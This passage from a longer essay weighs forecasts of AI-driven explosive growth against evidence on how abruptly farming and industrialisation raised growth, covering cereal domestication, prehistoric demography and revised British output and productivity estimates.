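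Hassabis's formula has at least two readings. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would be a hundred times the pace. But according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), he also told the Stanford audience that he meant a century of change in ten years, which is only ten times the pace.

Converting Hassabis's comparison into growth in world product, which he was not talking about, gives a rough idea of the scale. In Hanson's plain-sum model, output doubled about every 58 years between 1730 and 1903. Ten times that pace is a doubling about every six years, only about two and a half times as fast as Hanson's figure for the present economy. A hundred times that pace is a doubling every seven months, still much slower than a doubling every two weeks.

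By October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five he had given earlier in the year, but he still described a transformation that takes about a decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported that he expected a shakeout of 10 or 15 years before the benefits arrived in full. Hassabis is claiming that the change will be very fast in calendar years, but by Hanson's relative measure, a ten-year transition would be less abrupt than the Industrial Revolution. He uses the Industrial Revolution to convey the size of the change, not as evidence that AI will be fast.

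### Inferring from two or three cases

If each speed-up is a random draw from one unchanging distribution, as Hanson assumed, then after two draws the next is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. The chance that it falls between 60-fold and 250-fold is one in three. If the change from growing brains to growing human populations counts as a third case, the chance that the next speed-up falls within the range of the earlier ones rises to one in two. These estimates are generous because they assume that there will be another speed-up and that the old ones have been measured correctly. Hanson's own estimate of a half to three-quarters was a little higher, but he was judging whether the series would continue only "roughly".

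It is also unclear how many cases there are. In *Outside View of Singularity* Hanson counted "perhaps four": animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum he was reasonably confident of two and suggested there might be two earlier ones, going back to the growth of the universe after the Big Bang, though he called these very speculative. Adding the earlier cases enlarges the sample only by changing what is growing, from the universe to brains to human output. The plain-sum model also has an extra mode between farming and industry. Whether that mode counts as a real era greatly affects the forecast, because the two smallest speed-ups both involve it.

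Hanson selected his cases by their outcome, a problem that a bigger sample would not fix. He searched the record for large, lasting rises in growth, so every transition on his list came with one. A forecaster predicting AI's effect on growth needs a list of all the technologies that looked as promising as AI does, including those that left growth unchanged. Hanson knew that this list would be long. At the start of his debate with Yudkowsky, he said that sets of tools sometimes improve one another in a rapid "storm", but that such storms usually run out quickly. He thought that no more than three in human history had substantially changed world growth.

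Yudkowsky objected to grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together. To use one word for all of them, he wrote, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there." Hanson answered that the category was not arbitrary, because he was relying on concepts from growth economics that thousands of researchers had tested over decades on other systems whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge. That is a reasonable defence of using growth economics to think about AI, but it does not show that AI will be another of these rare transitions.

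These problems most weaken forecasts of a particular speed. The more cautious view, that growth could jump again, requires only one real jump in the past, and the Industrial Revolution was surely one, however long it took.

### Electricity, computing and other changes that left growth alone

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu argue over whether AI belongs on the list of exceptions. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu says that accelerations of this order are "something of a historical norm", given the transitions to farming and industry, and that several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. He therefore favors judging the arguments on their merits over starting from a very low probability.

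Matt Clancy, an economist, accepts the precedents but notes that electricity, modern chemistry and the computer each transformed daily life after the Industrial Revolution, yet are hard to see on a chart of US growth, which has stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century. Besiroglu replies that none of these inventions was a full substitute for human labour, as sufficiently advanced AI would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar explanation using the photocopier. The first successful plain-paper copier, released in 1959, saved researchers, including those designing better copiers, trips to the library. In principle this was a feedback loop, but each round added so little that the loop died out almost at once.

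Besiroglu's reply complicates the comparison with farming and industry. Ploughs and steam engines were not full substitutes for human labour either, and Clancy points out that economists do not usually attribute any of the past accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. The property that distinguishes AI from electricity therefore distinguishes it from these two precedents too. Besiroglu argues that there is still a similarity, because farming and industry supported many more people, who had more ideas, and AI could likewise multiply the number of minds at work. If he is right, AI does resemble the earlier transitions in an important way, but the argument then depends mainly on a theory of how ideas produce growth, and the abruptness of those transitions adds little support.

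Clancy himself explains the steady 2% growth with a model that applies to any kind of technology. In this model, by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, inventing things requires a large number of tasks, all of them essential. Suppose machines take over half of the tasks and do them instantly. Progress is still limited by the other half, and its speed only doubles if all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Now suppose that machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, while every remaining task needs 1% more work because ideas are getting harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and growth continues at the same rate for as long as both continue. Automation can therefore be constant and dramatic without raising the growth rate, much as it was in the twentieth century.

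Growth can escape this balance if machines take over tasks much faster than before, or if they take over all of them. Besiroglu expects the first and thinks the second is likely to follow. Past automation replaced small pieces of production, and engineers had to redesign machines and factories around each one, whereas one AI system could take on many tasks at once. He also disputes how much the remaining tasks would limit growth. If AI could do 75% of the tasks in the economy, he estimates, ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human labour, and computer manufacturers can supply digital workers quickly. Clancy answers that people could always build more cranes and industrial robots too, yet the growth rate did not change.

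If AI becomes able to do most or all of what people do, Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability on growth near the bottom of the explosive range, about 20% a year. At that rate, output would double in a little under four years, about a hundred times as long as the two-week doubling time Bostrom extrapolates.

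## How abruptly farming arrived

Hanson's claim that growth rose quickly compared with the old doubling time depends on how long the transition to farming took. V. Gordon Childe, who named this transition the Neolithic Revolution, took the word "revolution" from the Industrial Revolution and used it for an economic change large enough to make a population grow sharply. In 1950 he explained that he meant the culmination of a gradual change, not a sudden, violent event.

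Archaeologists now divide the shift to farming into several processes. In *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) define cultivation as working the soil and managing the plants that grow in it. Domestication is the physical change, over many plant generations, that makes cultivated plants differ from wild ones. They reserve the term "agriculture" for cultivation that has become a population's main economic activity. People can cultivate wild plants for centuries, and they can grow domesticated plants while still getting most of their food from the wild. Most regions also received their main crops from somewhere else, so the speed at which farming spread is separate from the speed at which it first developed.

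### How to recognise a domesticated cereal

When an ear of wild wheat or barley ripens, the stalk inside it breaks at the joints, and the pieces, called spikelets, drop to the ground with their grain. Wild wheat spikelets are shaped like arrowheads, which helps them work their way into the soil before ants and rodents find them. In domesticated cereals, the spikelets stay attached until someone threshes them. Plants with this trait, called non-shattering, do badly in the wild but suit farmers, who can carry home whole ears. Botanists usually treat non-shattering as the defining mark of a domesticated cereal.

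Archaeobotanists, who study ancient plant remains, can see this trait in charred fragments thousands of years old. A wild spikelet separates cleanly and leaves a smooth scar, while threshing tears a domesticated one loose and leaves a rough scar. Archaeobotanists can count both kinds in remains from sites of different ages to track how non-shattering plants became more common. A few rough scars don't prove that the plants at a site were domesticated, since about 10% of the scars in modern wild barley are rough too.

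They also measure the breadth and thickness of charred grains. Fuller and colleagues report that the seeds of most crops grew by 20% to 60% in one or two dimensions during domestication. But grains can also be bigger because the plant had more water, so size is harder to interpret than scars.

### How long domestication took

Around 1990, domestication looked as if it could have been very quick. Hillman and Davies, in *Proporcions de domesticació mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, a Catalan version of work they published in 1990, first estimated how often a non-shattering plant would appear by chance. They assumed one mutation per million plants in each generation, which for einkorn, an early kind of wheat, meant roughly one visibly non-shattering plant in every two to four million. At traditional sowing densities, that many plants grow on about one or two hectares.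 A family of five that got a quarter of its calories from cereals would have sown between 0.3 and 3 hectares, so a mutant would probably have appeared in its fields within five years. Even a plot of a tenth of a hectare would probably have produced one within 20 years.

If people cut or uprooted the ears when they were nearly ripe, some wild spikelets had already fallen, so the harvest contained a higher proportion of non-shattering grain than the crop had grown. When they sowed part of that harvest the following year, the non-shattering mutants became more common. Hillman and Davies measured this advantage by harvesting living wild-type crops with early methods, then put the results into a mathematical model. They concluded that a crop could become fully domesticated within 200 years, and perhaps within 20 or 30. The farmers need not have intended this, and would hardly have noticed the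 mutants until these made up perhaps 1% to 5% of the crop.

Hillman and Davies's experiments show how fast domestication could go under favourable conditions. They did not claim that every early farmer's crop had changed that fast. Some ways of harvesting give the mutants no advantage, and a crop harvested that way would have stayed wild until its growers obtained domesticated seed from elsewhere.

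Archaeological remains suggest a much slower process. Tanno and Willcox (2006), in *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?*, found that non-shattering wheat appeared in the Fertile Crescent about 9,500 years ago, roughly a thousand years after they think cultivation began. Shattering forms were still common in cultivated fields about 7,500 years ago. Using larger collections, Fuller and colleagues concluded that the shift to non-shattering took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years. *Between domestication and civilization* gives 2,000 to 3,000 years for cereals in both western Asia and China, though the process ended about 3,000 years later in China.

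Barley has the fullest record in western Asia. *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) reports that barley remains from before about 11,500 years ago are almost entirely wild. Between 11,000 and 10,500 years ago, non-shattering forms reach 30% at a few sites, and after about 9,400 years ago some sites have only non-shattering barley. For rice in the Lower Yangtze region, the non-shattering share rose from less than 15% about 7,700 years ago to 47% a millennium later. No known site was occupied for the whole process, so researchers must piece the sequence together from many. But at Tianluoshan, a rice-growing village that lasted 300 to 400 years, the rise was gradual within a single settlement.

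The experiments and the remains imply very different rates of change. Wheat and barley mostly fertilise themselves, so nearly all of a mutant's offspring are also mutants. If non-shattering plants start at one in a million, they must gain about 10% on the wild plants every year to make up 99% of the crop in 200 years. Allaby and colleagues estimated the advantage from the remains and mostly found values between 0.1% and 0.5%. At a steady 0.3%, the same change would take about 6,100 years.

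That is twice as long as the change archaeologists have documented. Allaby and colleagues infer that weak selection had begun long before, during the last Ice Age, possibly because foragers who harvested wild stands already favoured plants that held on to their grain. They date its start in barley to about 12,500 years ago in the northern Levant, the eastern Mediterranean region, and to about 22,000 years ago in the southern Levant. These dates are very rough because the team assumed that selection had always been as weak as it was at the earliest sites.

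Real farmers took much longer to domesticate crops than those in the model, possibly because they topped up their seed from wild stands, left fields fallow or changed their harvesting methods from year to year. Domestication also involved dozens of genes, and a plant population can withstand only limited selection on all of them at once. The process sped up at times. In wheat and barley, selection was strongest between about 10,500 and 9,500 years ago, and in the northern Levant it strengthened as people adopted new kinds of sickle.

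Some domestications were faster. Fuller and colleagues cite einkorn on Cyprus, where grain size increased about ten times as fast as on the mainland, perhaps because the island's crop could not interbreed with wild plants. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* (2025) estimates that rye's domestication in Europe took only 500 to 1,000 years. But rye had been growing there as a weed or minor crop among people who had farmed for thousands of years, so it may not be a good guide to how quickly the first cereals were domesticated.

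### Objections to the slow account

The main alternative to the slow view is that people in south-eastern Turkey and northern Syria knowingly domesticated the region's founding crops in one short episode, and that farmers then carried them across the Levant. *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural Economies* describes both views. Researchers who favour the fast one doubt that scar counts can measure the speed of domestication at all.

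Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, base their doubts on wheat genetics. Emmer, another early wheat, has two sets of chromosomes that each carry a gene for shattering. If only one of the two genes mutates, the top of the ear falls apart and the bottom stays whole. A single plant can therefore leave both smooth and rough scars, and the mixture at a site depends on when people harvested. An early harvest brings in the whole ear, while a late one brings in mostly the lower half. Peleg and colleagues found such plants growing wild in Israel and suggest that foragers could have noticed them and chosen them for sowing.

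This problem is serious for emmer, which also has one of the thinnest records, with only 672 identifiable fragments in the data that Allaby and colleagues used. The objection is weaker for barley, where a mutation in either of two genes can make the whole ear non-shattering, but barley still shows a slow rise, as does rice. Changes in harvest time could produce a mixture at any one site, but they would be unlikely to produce a similar upward drift in different crops on two sides of Asia.

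Grain size has turned out to be less reliable. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, compared remains from Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two early settlements in southern Jordan. People lived at el-Hemmeh between about 11,400 and 10,700 years ago, when its barley and emmer were still wild, judging by the scars, and again between about 9,500 and 9,000 years ago, when both were domesticated. The average barley grain hardly changed, measuring 2.40 by 1.64 mm in the earlier period and 2.47 by 1.77 mm in the later one.

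Whitlam and colleagues then analysed the carbon in individual grains, which reflects how much water the plant had while the grain was forming. Larger grains had generally grown in wetter conditions, although at el-Hemmeh water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size. The weeds found with the earlier cereals were typical of land that people did not till every year. Archaeologists had often treated large grains at early sites as a sign of cultivation, so some of the earliest dates for cultivation now have less support.

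The evidence from El-Hemmeh doesn't show how fast domestication was. The scars changed at some point in the 1,200 years between the two settlements, and the change could have taken Hillman and Davies's two centuries or much longer. The case for a slow process rests on the regional sequences and is fairly strong. Two or three thousand years is a reasonable estimate for the main cereals, though the start of the process is less certain than its end.

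### Growing plants without depending on them

People may have tried cultivation much earlier. Ohalo II was a camp of brush huts on the shore of the Sea of Galilee about 23,000 years ago. Soon after its inhabitants left, the lake rose and sealed the remains in low-oxygen mud. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* (Snir, Nadel and colleagues, 2015) describes about 150,000 seeds and fruits from the site, including wild wheat, barley and oats, and nearly 16,000 seeds from 13 species that are now common weeds. Most of the weed seeds came from corn cleavers, a plant that seldom grows in the Levant outside cultivated fields. The camp also contained flint blades with the kind of polish left by cutting cereal stems.

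At Ohalo II, about 36% of the barley fragments and 25% of the wheat fragments have rough, domestic-type scars, far more than in a normal wild stand. Snir and colleagues suggest that the inhabitants sowed small trial plots and that the plants had begun to change in response, though they do not claim that the cereals were domesticated. They also consider that the inhabitants might have gathered the cereals and weeds together in the wild. If the inhabitants did sow plots, people knew how to grow cereals some 11,000 years before farming took hold, but archaeologists have found no sign that anyone continued the practice.

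Even people who had fully domesticated crops did not become farmers straight away. The archaeologist Bruce Smith used the phrase "low-level food production" for societies that grew some of their food but lived mainly from wild plants, game and fish. He argued that this could be a stable way of life lasting thousands of years, rather than a brief stage on the way to agriculture. In eastern North America, people had domesticated several seed crops by 4,500 to 4,000 years ago, but they came to prefer these to wild nuts only within the last 2,000 years. *Barley (Hordeum vulgare) in the Okhotsk culture (5th–10th century AD)* describes hunter-gatherers in northern Japan who were still using barley to supplement their diet.

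Fuller and colleagues report similar delays elsewhere in the world:

| Region | Domesticated crops in use | Later sign of large-scale farming | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern North America | 4,500–4,000 years ago | Crops overtake wild nuts, less than 2,000 years ago | Over 2,000 years |
| Balsas region, Mexico | Maize, 8,700 years ago | Slash-and-burn clearing, 7,600 years ago | 1,100 years |
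| Ñanchoc Valley, Peru | Several crops, 8,000 years ago | Irrigation ditches, about 6,000 years ago | 2,000 years |
| Northern China | Millets, 8,000–7,500 years ago | Forest clearance, 5,000 years ago | 2,500–3,000 years |

The delays are only approximate, because the signs in the third column differ from place to place and people can depend on crops without clearing forests or digging ditches. But the delays matter for any argument about growth, because a few rows of squash beside a camp would add little to total output, even if the squash was fully domesticated. In south-west Asia, the whole change from mobile foraging to settled farming and herding lasted from about 15,000 to 9,000 years ago, according to *Harvesting cereals at Tappeh Sang-e Chakhmaq and the introduction of farming*.

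### What cemeteries reveal about births

Since estimates of prehistoric output rest on population, the most direct way to test Hanson's claim is to check whether population growth changed when farming arrived. The French researcher Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel looked for such a change by studying the share of skeletons in cemeteries that came from people who died between the ages of 5 and 19. When women have more children, young people make up a larger share of the living and therefore of the dead, even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same. A rise in the share of young skeletons can therefore indicate a rise in births.

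Bocquet-Appel ordered the cemeteries by when they were used relative to the local arrival of farming. In Europe, the share of immature skeletons rose abruptly by 20% to 30% over 500 to 700 years, according to a passage by him quoted in Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006). He and Stephan Naji then found a similar pattern in 60 prehistoric cemeteries in the Americas. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), which drew on 133 cemeteries, he estimated that women were having about two more children each, and called the change the Neolithic Demographic Transition. *A world full of children*, a blog post about that article, mentions one possible reason, which is that women who stayed in one place may not have needed to space their children as widely as women who moved camp.

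Two extra births per woman could not have produced rapid growth for long. If foraging women had four children each and two lived to become parents, the population would have stayed level. If farming women had six and three survived, the population would have doubled about every 43 years and grown about eleven-million-fold in a thousand years. So deaths must have risen too. Bocquet-Appel proposed that births rose first and deaths soon followed, after which the two rose almost together and growth settled slightly above zero.

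The cemetery evidence thus shows an abrupt change in how people lived and died, but it does not show that population size changed abruptly. Higher mortality among older children would also increase the share of young skeletons, and people who were never buried in a cemetery are missing from the evidence. Lining up the sites by the local arrival of farming makes a regional change easy to see, but it removes the thousands of years between changes in different regions.

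### Growth rates from radiocarbon dates

Researchers can estimate changes in population from radiocarbon dates. A larger population lights more fires and produces more rubbish, so it should leave more charcoal, bone and nutshell for archaeologists to date. Each date is a range of probable years. Researchers add up these ranges for all the dated finds in a region and treat the resulting curve as a guide to relative population.

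*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid et al., 2016) used this method to compare foragers with societies that were taking up farming at the same time. Both grew at about 0.04% a year over the long run. Archaeology's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* (2015) reported that the foragers, who lived in what are now Wyoming and Colorado, grew at 0.041% a year, the same rate as European farmers. Zahid and colleagues found this rate worldwide for most of the past 12,000 years, and thought that climate or human biology might have set it, whether people foraged or farmed.

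At 0.04% a year, a population doubles in about 1,700 years. By that figure, the foragers of the past 12,000 years grew more than a hundred times as fast as the foraging average in Hanson's model, and about half as fast as its farmers. Earlier foragers could not have grown this fast for long, because 0.04% a year multiplies a population 55-fold in 10,000 years. Growth must therefore have sped up among foragers, perhaps as the climate warmed after the Ice Age. Much of the acceleration that Hanson attributed to farming may have had another cause.

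Evidence from eastern North America also suggests that farming did not always start population growth. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes how Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to trace the population there. It nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. The first domesticated plants appeared about 200 years later. Crowding may have led people to grow crops, in which case farming was at first a result of population growth.

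Radiocarbon curves can mislead in several ways. Older material has had more time to decay, so fewer old finds survive and the curve can rise even if the population stayed constant. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* (2017), a study of Europe and the Near East, lowers its growth rate from 0.044% to 0.034% a year after correcting for this loss. Converting radiocarbon ages into calendar years also produces false peaks, and the same study attributes one about 9,500 years ago to this effect. Archaeologists have also taken far more dates from some sites than others. Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes how one team removed duplicate dates to reduce this problem. Differences in settlement size are harder to correct for, because a small camp and a large village may each leave a similar number of dated finds. Foragers usually lived in smaller groups,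 so the method can understate the growth that came with farming.

Long averages also hide shorter swings. The same study of Europe and the Near East found steady growth with no lasting break from the trend among the last foragers, although the population curve ran above that trend for about 500 years while farming was spreading through most of Europe. Populations fluctuated much more within individual regions. *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (Shennan, Downey and colleagues, 2013) found that populations boomed after farming arrived and later crashed.

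Booms of this kind are compatible with the slow growth that Zahid and colleagues measured. If a region's population quadrupled in the first 300 years of farming, then fell by 55% and otherwise stayed level, it would be 1.8 times its original size after 1,500 years, an average growth rate of 0.04% a year. Its cemeteries could show a burst of births even though its long-run growth rate was not unusual. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared European cemeteries with radiocarbon dates and found that both pointed to faster growth after farming arrived.

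Equal growth rates during the transition also don't establish how fast populations grew afterwards. Zahid and colleagues compared foragers with societies that were just becoming farmers, whereas Hanson's farming rate comes mostly from the later millennia of cities and states. Farming may have raised the number of people that land could eventually support long before the effect appeared in the world total. Hanson's model is roughly consistent with such a delay.

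### The spread across Europe

Farming reached south-eastern Europe about 8,500 years ago and Scandinavia about 6,000 years ago. According to *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic crop package*, the frontier moved about a kilometre a year on average, or 25 km in a generation. It moved faster along the Mediterranean coast, where people could travel by boat. It generally moved slowest where migrating farmers had to bring crops with them, and faster where the existing inhabitants took up farming.

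Farming could take 2,500 years to spread across a continent and still pass through a single valley very quickly. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds a marked rise in population that began with farming about 8,100 years ago and peaked 600 years later. In Britain and Ireland, the number of dated finds rises sharply between about 4000 and 3850 BCE, just as the first cereals appear. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* estimates that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu shifted about a century after the earliest rice farming.

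Ancient DNA shows that in some places farming came with a new population. Europe's early farmers descended mostly from farmers in Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and had little ancestry from the foragers already living in Europe. In Britain and Denmark, the foragers' ancestry had almost disappeared within a few centuries of the farmers' arrival about 6,000 years ago. In parts of central Europe and Spain, however, forager ancestry became more common again over the following millennium or two, so foragers must have survived nearby and eventually mixed with the farmers. Geneticists can study only the skeletons that survive, so they could easily miss a small group that left few graves.

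*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) models how encounters between foragers and farmers might have gone in Denmark, Spain and Portugal, and Japan. The model reproduces the rise and fall in the number of radiocarbon dates for each group fairly well. In the model, foragers in all three regions began to suffer noticeably once there were roughly one or two farmers for every ten foragers. A community of foragers could therefore have lived beside a few farming households for some time before its numbers began to fall.

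### How sudden the transition was

The transition was slow relative to a human lifetime wherever people domesticated their own crops. Domesticating a cereal could take 2,500 years, or about 100 human generations, and the full change to settled farming in south-west Asia took about 240 generations. Someone born in the middle of it would have inherited both wild and cultivated foods and probably passed both on.

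Even a 6,000-year transition to farming would be only 0.3% as long as the two million years of foraging before it. Hanson, however, compares the transition with the foragers' doubling time. If that was 1,700 years just before farming, as the radiocarbon evidence indicates, a 4,000-year transition took more than two doublings, and the equivalent today would be about 35 years instead of three months. The radiocarbon growth rate may be too high, especially for the period just before farming began, but it would have to be more than double the true rate for a 4,000-year transition to fit within a single doubling. Farming therefore supports an abrupt takeoff less strongly than it would if Hanson's figures were right.

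The most abrupt changes happened in places like Denmark and Britain, where farming replaced foraging within a few centuries or less. An already large farming population brought in crops and animals that had taken thousands of years to develop. These cases are a reasonable precedent for what can happen when a mature technology arrives from outside, but they are not evidence that anyone can develop such a technology quickly.

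## How abruptly industrial growth arrived

Nobody kept national accounts during the Industrial Revolution, but historians have much better evidence for it than for the arrival of farming. Many records of wages, prices, rents, trade and baptisms survive, and economic historians have used them to reconstruct British output year by year. Earlier estimates showed growth accelerating sharply around 1800, but revisions since the 1960s show it rising over most of a century.

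### How the British estimates changed

In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published long-run estimates of British growth that showed a sharp acceleration in the last decades of the eighteenth century. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts (2019) compares growth estimates from the early 1980s, which rely on Deane and Cole's work for the years up to 1860, with modern ones. The table gives average growth in per cent a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

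| Period | Output, older | Output, revised | TFP, older | TFP, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | – | 0.67 | – | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7 | 1.62 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.5 | 2.36 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.2 | 2.38 | 1.4 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.8 | 1.86 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The older series has a single average for 1761 to 1800, which hides any speed-up within those years. Its fifth period runs to 1860.

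Output growth more than doubles around 1800 in the older series, but in the revised one it rises in stages from the 1760s to the 1830s. Productivity growth took even longer to pick up. From 1800 to 1830, total factor productivity grew about a seventh as fast as economists had believed in 1981, and its growth reached its nineteenth-century peak only after 1856. Part of this revision comes from counting hours worked instead of workers, and Crafts warns that the early figures for hours are not very reliable.

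One of the two main sources of the output revision is the price index that Deane and Cole used. They estimated national income in money terms for certain years and divided it by the index to get real output. The index was unsuitable, and if an index falls faster than the prices people actually pay, real output seems to grow faster than it did.

The other source is the weight that historians gave to each industry. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew about 23-fold and iron output 4.5-fold, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. Walther Hoffmann, who compiled an early index of industrial production, had no data for many trades and assumed they grew at the average rate of the others. This raised the effective weights of cotton and iron from 6% to 12% each.

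To see how much this matters, suppose every industry except cotton and iron doubled its output in those 45 years. If cotton and iron each made up 6% of industry at the start, total industrial output would have grown 3.4-fold, or 2.8% a year. If they each made up 12%, it would have grown 4.8-fold, or 3.6% a year. Crafts and C. Knick Harley, working separately in the early 1980s and together in 1992, gave the slower-growing industries their proper weight and estimated much lower growth rates.

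In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated the yearly output of farming, industry and services from 1270 to 1870, for England before 1700 and for Great Britain afterwards. Their figures broadly confirm those of Crafts and Harley, but show slightly slower growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. If Britain reached its Victorian level of income more slowly than historians had thought, it must have started out richer. Some of the growth that Deane and Cole placed after 1780 had therefore happened earlier.

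*Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* estimates productivity from what workers, landowners and owners of capital earned, rather than from quantities produced, and also finds slow growth with a modest acceleration after 1800. Newer employment data show that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had assumed, so the later rise in industrial output came from a smaller increase in the number of workers. Crafts concludes that output per industrial worker grew faster than he and others had estimated in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. The estimates for the whole economy barely change.

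### Looking for a break in the trend

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) used Broadberry's figures to look for dates when the growth rate changed. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of output, with a bend wherever the trend seemed to shift. Output per person grew by about 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822, and 1.03% after that.

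For more than forty years in the late seventeenth century, income per person grew nearly as fast as it did under Queen Victoria, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap. Growth then fell by two-thirds, so someone who expected the first acceleration to last would have been wrong for more than a century.

Hanson's argument is about total output, which began growing faster after 1781, about forty years before the 1822 break in output per person. Britain's total output grew by 0.60% a year from 1477 to 1781 and by 2.04% a year from 1782 to 1913. Its population was also growing faster from the 1780s, so output per person rose little until the 1820s.

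Crafts and Mills chose these dates by eye because they considered the automatic methods for finding several breaks too immature for data like these. They started from Broadberry and colleagues' account, then checked that nearby dates fitted less well. An earlier statistical study of the same estimates, extended to 2011, allowed two breaks in output per person and put them in 1582 and 1853, neither of which is close to any date Crafts and Mills chose.

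It is also doubtful that the trend bent sharply. When Crafts and Mills replaced the straight line for total output after 1781 with a curve, the fit improved. With the curve, growth steps up to about 1.35% a year in 1782, then keeps rising to a peak of 2.27% in 1857. This agrees with the smooth industrial transition Hanson found in his own model of world product. A third approach, which smooths the whole series without assuming any breaks, has margins of error so wide that no two periods differ significantly, even before and after industrialisation. Crafts and Mills reject that as a conclusion about history, but it shows that much of the precision in the dates comes from assuming straight lines.

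### Dating productivity from wages and population

A team of economists avoided output estimates altogether. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, worked from English wages and population between 1250 and 1860, which are among the best-measured figures for so long a period. Their reasoning is that because the amount of land is fixed, wages fall as the population grows. In its simplest form, the relationship is

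log wage = constant + log productivity − *α* × log population.

The Black Death of 1348 can be used to estimate *α* because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an *α* of 0.70, which means that halving the population would raise wages by about 62%. Any rise in wages that a fall in population cannot explain then counts as productivity growth.

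Plague roughly halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. In 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests no lasting gain in productivity over those three centuries. Population and wages then rose together for much of the seventeenth century, which had not happened before.

Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth began around 1600, at about 2% per decade, and rose to 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. They estimated the first date from the data, allowing any date between 1550 and 1800. The 1600s was the most likely decade, but in the simplest version of the model the chance that the break came before 1680 is only 73%. They fixed the second date at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution, rather than estimating it, and measured growth on either side.

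The estimated size of the second acceleration in English productivity, around 1810, depends heavily on how Bouscasse and colleagues treat land. Before steam, most energy came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal reduced this dependence on land. If land mattered less, a growing population depressed wages less, so a smaller rise in productivity is enough to explain why wages held up. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity growth of 5% per decade when they let the importance of land decline after 1760, but 16% when they hold it constant, or 19% in a simpler version without capital. The same wage and population data can therefore support either a yes or a no on whether productivity accelerated abruptly.

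The estimates also changed between drafts. The original abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), puts growth at 4% per decade until 1810, followed by "a rapid acceleration". A later draft, *When Did Growth Begin?* (2023), puts it at 3% per decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. By 2024 the figures were 2% and 5%, with ranges of 1–4% and 3–8% that overlap slightly. The break around 1600 appears in every version, which makes it the paper's firmest result. But growth of 2% per decade is only 0.2% a year, or about 8% over a forty-year working life, so few people would have noticed it.

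Bouscasse and colleagues assume that employers paid workers what their labour added to output, or a steady fraction of it. If employers gradually lost the power to hold wages down, the resulting rise in wages would look like productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think this happened too slowly to matter much. Gregory Clark, who supplied much of their wage data, used other methods and estimated that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to an error in the better-known version of Clark's series.

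### Growth by equal amounts

All of these estimates describe growth in percentages. The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2023) that productivity instead rises by roughly the same amount every year. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2% at first and 1% once productivity reaches 200. On this view, a slowly declining growth rate is normal, and a historical break is a change in the size of the yearly gain.

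Philippon tracked British productivity until 1930 and American productivity afterwards, setting the 1930 level at 1. Productivity stayed at about 0.3 until 1650, then rose by about 0.001 a year until 1830, 0.0046 a year until 1930 and 0.042 a year after that. In percentage terms, annual growth jumped from about 0.2% to 0.9% in 1830 and from about 0.5% to 4% in 1930. The 1930 break, which he links to the widespread use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, is much larger than the breaks of 1650 and 1830, which are connected with early industry.

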